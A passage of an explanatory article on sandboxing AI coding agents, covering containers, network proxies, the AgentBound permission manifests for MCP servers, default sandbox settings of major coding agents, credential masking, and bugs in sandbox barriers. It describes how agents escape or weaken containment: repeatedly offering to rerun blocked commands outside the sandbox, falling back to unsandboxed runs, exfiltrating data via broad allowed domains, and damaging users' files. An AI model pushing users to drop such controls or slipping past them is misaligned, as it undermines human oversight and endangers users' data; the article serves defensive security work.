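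A Mac program can also ask another application to do something by sending it a message called an Apple Event. The other application runs outside the sandbox, so it could become the kind of confused deputy Hardy described. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these messages by default, and Anthropic warns that allowing them removes the protection against running code outside the sandbox.

A container gives a process its own view of the file system. The person who sets up the container chooses which directories it includes and whether each is read-only or writable. If Ana's letters aren't in those directories, no path inside the container leads to them. A container can also have its own network, with no connection to the outside.

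Containers share the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel can affect all of them. gVisor, which Gemini CLI supports on Linux, puts a second kernel, written in Go, between the container and the host's kernel. Docker sells sandboxes that are small virtual machines, each with its own kernel. It advertises "no path back to the host", but that claim is too strong if the agent shares a project directory with the user, who may later run what the agent wrote there.

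None of these mechanisms is good at limiting a program to named websites, because the kernel handles numeric addresses. Claude Code, for example, lets a sandboxed command reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and checks host names. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database clients, can't connect even to a permitted host.

### Why Trail of Bits puts the sandbox first

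Trail of Bits ranks a sandbox as the best defence for agents that run commands, because it can keep a malicious command from affecting the rest of the machine. Tool handlers that validate the model's arguments come second. They put the validation in one place, where developers can reuse and review it.

Lists of safe commands rank last among the defenses because the permitted programs have too many options to filter. Trail of Bits calls this approach "fundamentally a losing battle". It also recommends logging every command and checking with the user when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious.

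The company based its ranking on audits and reasoning, not on a measured comparison, and nobody seems to have made a good one. Rashidi finds that researchers test isolation and permission systems against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. Adversa's survey offers some support for the ranking, since the two agents that ran in containers were protected until the user switched to local mode.

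A developer can use both handler checks and a sandbox. The handler can reject a bad request with a useful error message, and the sandbox can limit the harm from requests that the handler wrongly accepts.

### AgentBound: permissions for MCP servers

Someone has to decide what each sandbox permits. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every MCP server come with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs. The list of possible permissions, based on Android's, includes reading files, running commands and contacting the network.

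The manifest might specify that Ana's server reads files, but not which ones. Ana chooses the directory when the server starts, and AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that includes only that directory. If an agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't list, AgentBound stops. The server's code doesn't change.

AgentBound restricts network access by looking up each permitted host name at the start, adding the resulting addresses to the container's firewall and blocking everything else. This avoids the repeated lookup behind OpenClaw's rebinding flaw. But AgentBound installs the server's package before it applies the firewall, so any installation script would run with the network open. A developer could close this gap by installing the package in a separate container that has none of the user's files.

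#### Generating the policies

Developers can write a manifest by hand or generate a draft from the server's code. In the tests, one language model read the code and wrote five drafts, and another combined them. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers. Network access was the most common permission (83%), followed by reading environment variables (80%) and reading files (74%).

They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers, and 71 never replied. Of the 25 who did, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is

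17 ÷ (17 + 4),

so it depends on 21 people, who may have been unusually interested in permissions.

The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones on 17 permissions each. The generated manifests matched in 787 of 816 decisions, or 96%. This figure is inflated because most servers need only a few permissions, which made many of the decisions easy. Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests were completely right.

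The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. A missing permission stops the server from doing something it should, which somebody will notice, whereas an unnecessary one weakens the protection silently. Bühler and colleagues report 23 missing permissions and six unnecessary ones. If c is the number of permissions that the generator correctly included, then

precision = c ÷ (c + 6), and recall = c ÷ (c + 23),

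so recall should be lower than precision. The paper gives a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.94. Perhaps the researchers averaged the scores in some other way, or swapped the two kinds of error. The developers who replied complained only about unnecessary permissions.

#### Security and overhead

Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal a private key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it over the network. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When access to the key file was also blocked, it couldn't read the key.

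They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that it stopped all the attacks in eight servers, some in one and none in five. For example, it blocked a maps server from contacting a host missing from its policy, but it did not block SQL injection in a server that needed access to its database. That is a serious gap, since SQL injection was the most common flaw that Oliveira and Fiser confirmed in their sweep of MCP servers.

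The researchers conclude that AgentBound prevents every attack that targets system resources and goes beyond the permitted access, which is close to true by definition. The eight successes are better evidence, but the researchers had written or checked the manifests, and a tester approved the right permissions. The results therefore show how AgentBound performs with a good policy, and ordinary users may approve worse ones.

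Excluding installation, servers took between 0.09 and 0.43 seconds longer to start in the container. Ordinary operations such as reading a file took less than a millisecond longer on average. Someone waiting for a model's reply would be unlikely to notice either delay.

### What the main coding agents do by default

Coding agents have quite different defaults. The table shows the limits on shell commands that their documentation describes. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the last three columns apply only after the user turns the sandbox on.

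| Agent | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | What they can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October 2026) | no | working directory and a temporary directory | most of the computer | hosts that the user or a classifier approves |
| Codex (July 2026) | yes | workspace and temporary directories | files beyond the workspace, unless restricted | off |
| Cursor (November 2026) | yes, for commands that can work in it | workspace and temporary directories | files beyond the workspace, unless restricted | a built-in list of developer sites |
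| Gemini CLI on macOS (August 2026) | no | project directory | most files | open |

Codex has the strictest network default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network. *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI requires its own staff to use the sandbox, which allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

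Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default mode in May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes it as running approved commands immediately and most others in the sandbox. A classifier reviews the commands that need more access. Since October, users have also been able to turn on a setting that requires approval for reading files outside the workspace.

The editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tool by default, whereas most of these sandboxes cover only shell commands. Claude Code's sandbox covers neither its file tools nor local MCP servers, so those servers run with all the user's access. OpenAI's *Permissions* likewise says that MCP servers rely on their own controls rather than the sandbox.

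Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would not protect Ana from a path flaw in a file server she had connected to Claude Code. The boundary between the sandboxed and unsandboxed parts can also create vulnerabilities. In CVE-2026-39861, Claude Code's unsandboxed process followed a link that a sandboxed command had made. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or its separate sandbox program, which puts the file tools and local MCP servers under the same limits.

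### Why people switch it off

People soon turn off a sandbox that blocks real work. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 41 of them the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked tests or project builds. The agent then offers to run the command again without the sandbox, and the researchers found that repeated offers push people to turn it off entirely. People chose to post these reports, so 41 in 290 doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

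If Ana has written a rule that approves a command, that rule also lets Claude Code retry the command outside the sandbox without asking her. And if the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Users can turn off both behaviours. Codex instead refuses to run a command if it can't enforce the chosen policy.

A better response to a blocked command is to add only the access it needs. Gemini CLI shows the user which directory or network access a command requires and grants it only for that run. Zed also shows the agent's reason for the request. These requests are still easy to approve out of habit, but a mistaken approval exposes one more directory instead of the whole account.

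Even with the sandbox on, people can lose files inside the project, because the agent has to be able to change them. Of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, 42% involved files outside the project, so most of the damage was probably inside it.

YoloFS is a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It also records what each command changed so that the agent can undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and corrected the problem in eight. In the other three, the changes still stayed out of the real files until the user could review them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

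### Credentials and network access

Many useful tasks require passwords or access tokens. If Ana's agent publishes her recipes to a website, the publishing program needs her token for that site. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands, including malicious ones, read files that contain such tokens. The user has to list the files to protect.

Anthropic offers an alternative called masking. The command receives a meaningless placeholder instead of the token. When it sends a request to a host that Ana has approved for that token, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. The command never holds the token, so it can't write the token to a log or send it elsewhere. It can still misuse the token at the approved site, for example by deleting recipes there.

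Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, and it is less useful for files on a Mac, where Claude Code blocks access to the file instead of masking its contents. OpenAI uses a simpler method in the cloud version of Codex. The system makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes the secrets before the agent starts.

Network access is harder to make safe because attackers can also use popular sites. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let a program send data out, since anyone can have an account there. Cursor's default allowlist includes `github.com` and `google.com`. A developer who works on sensitive files should use Cursor's setting to replace that list with the few hosts the project needs.

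### Files that take effect later

A command that stays within its sandbox can still affect what happens outside it. If it changes a build script in the project, the user may later run that script with full permissions. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and package hooks are sensitive for this reason.

Agent makers protect some of the riskiest files. Claude Code's sandbox makes its own settings, editor settings and Git's configuration read-only, even inside the workspace. Codex protects its settings and the whole `.git` directory. Like Anthropic's repaired Git server, it also follows Git's pointer files and protects the directory they name. Zed doesn't let an agent request write access to `.git`, because programs stored there can run outside the sandbox.

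These blocklists can't include ordinary build scripts, because an agent often has to edit them. The user can review changes to the scripts before running them, or run the build in a sandbox as well.

A downloaded project can also bring its own sandbox settings. In Cursor, a project's settings file takes priority over the user's, so it is worth reading before opening a stranger's project, although it can't override an administrator's policy or the built-in protections. Anthropic has moved towards giving the user priority. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after the user had turned them off in their own settings.

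### Mistakes in the barrier itself

The software that sets up a sandbox has to handle paths, links and addresses, so it can have the same old bugs. One was CVE-2024-21626 in runc, the program that many container systems use to start containers. Rashidi describes how runc accidentally left a container with an open descriptor for a host directory, which gave access to files outside the container. The maintainers fixed the bug in version 1.1.12. In Cursor, a path bug in the unsandboxed file tool (CVE-2026-50549) exposed the program that started the sandbox.

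The proxies have had the same address problems as OpenClaw. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address a permitted host name resolved to, including one on the user's own machine. It now refuses such names by default. OpenAI acknowledges that the check in Codex's optional proxy reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it, because the proxy doesn't pin the address it checked. OpenAI recommends another control at a lower level of the network for users who face hostile name servers.

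These bugs are a reason to install updates, but a sandbox is still worth using. When a tool and its sandbox have separate checks, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in both.

The person who writes the policy can make mistakes too. Rashidi points out that the research on enforcement assumes an honest policy author and doesn't address errors in the policy itself. Claude Code's path syntax makes such errors easy. In its sandbox settings, a path that starts with one slash begins at the top of the file system. In its permission rules, the same path begins at the project, and a path from the top needs two slashes. If Ana copied `/home/ana/letters` from the sandbox settings to the permission rules, she would protect a directory inside the project that probably doesn't exist.

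Users can catch some of these errors with a harmless test. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create an empty file in the home directory. The attempt should fail if the sandbox is working and that directory isn't on the permitted list. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox, so Ana could use it to test whether a sandboxed program can open one of her letters.
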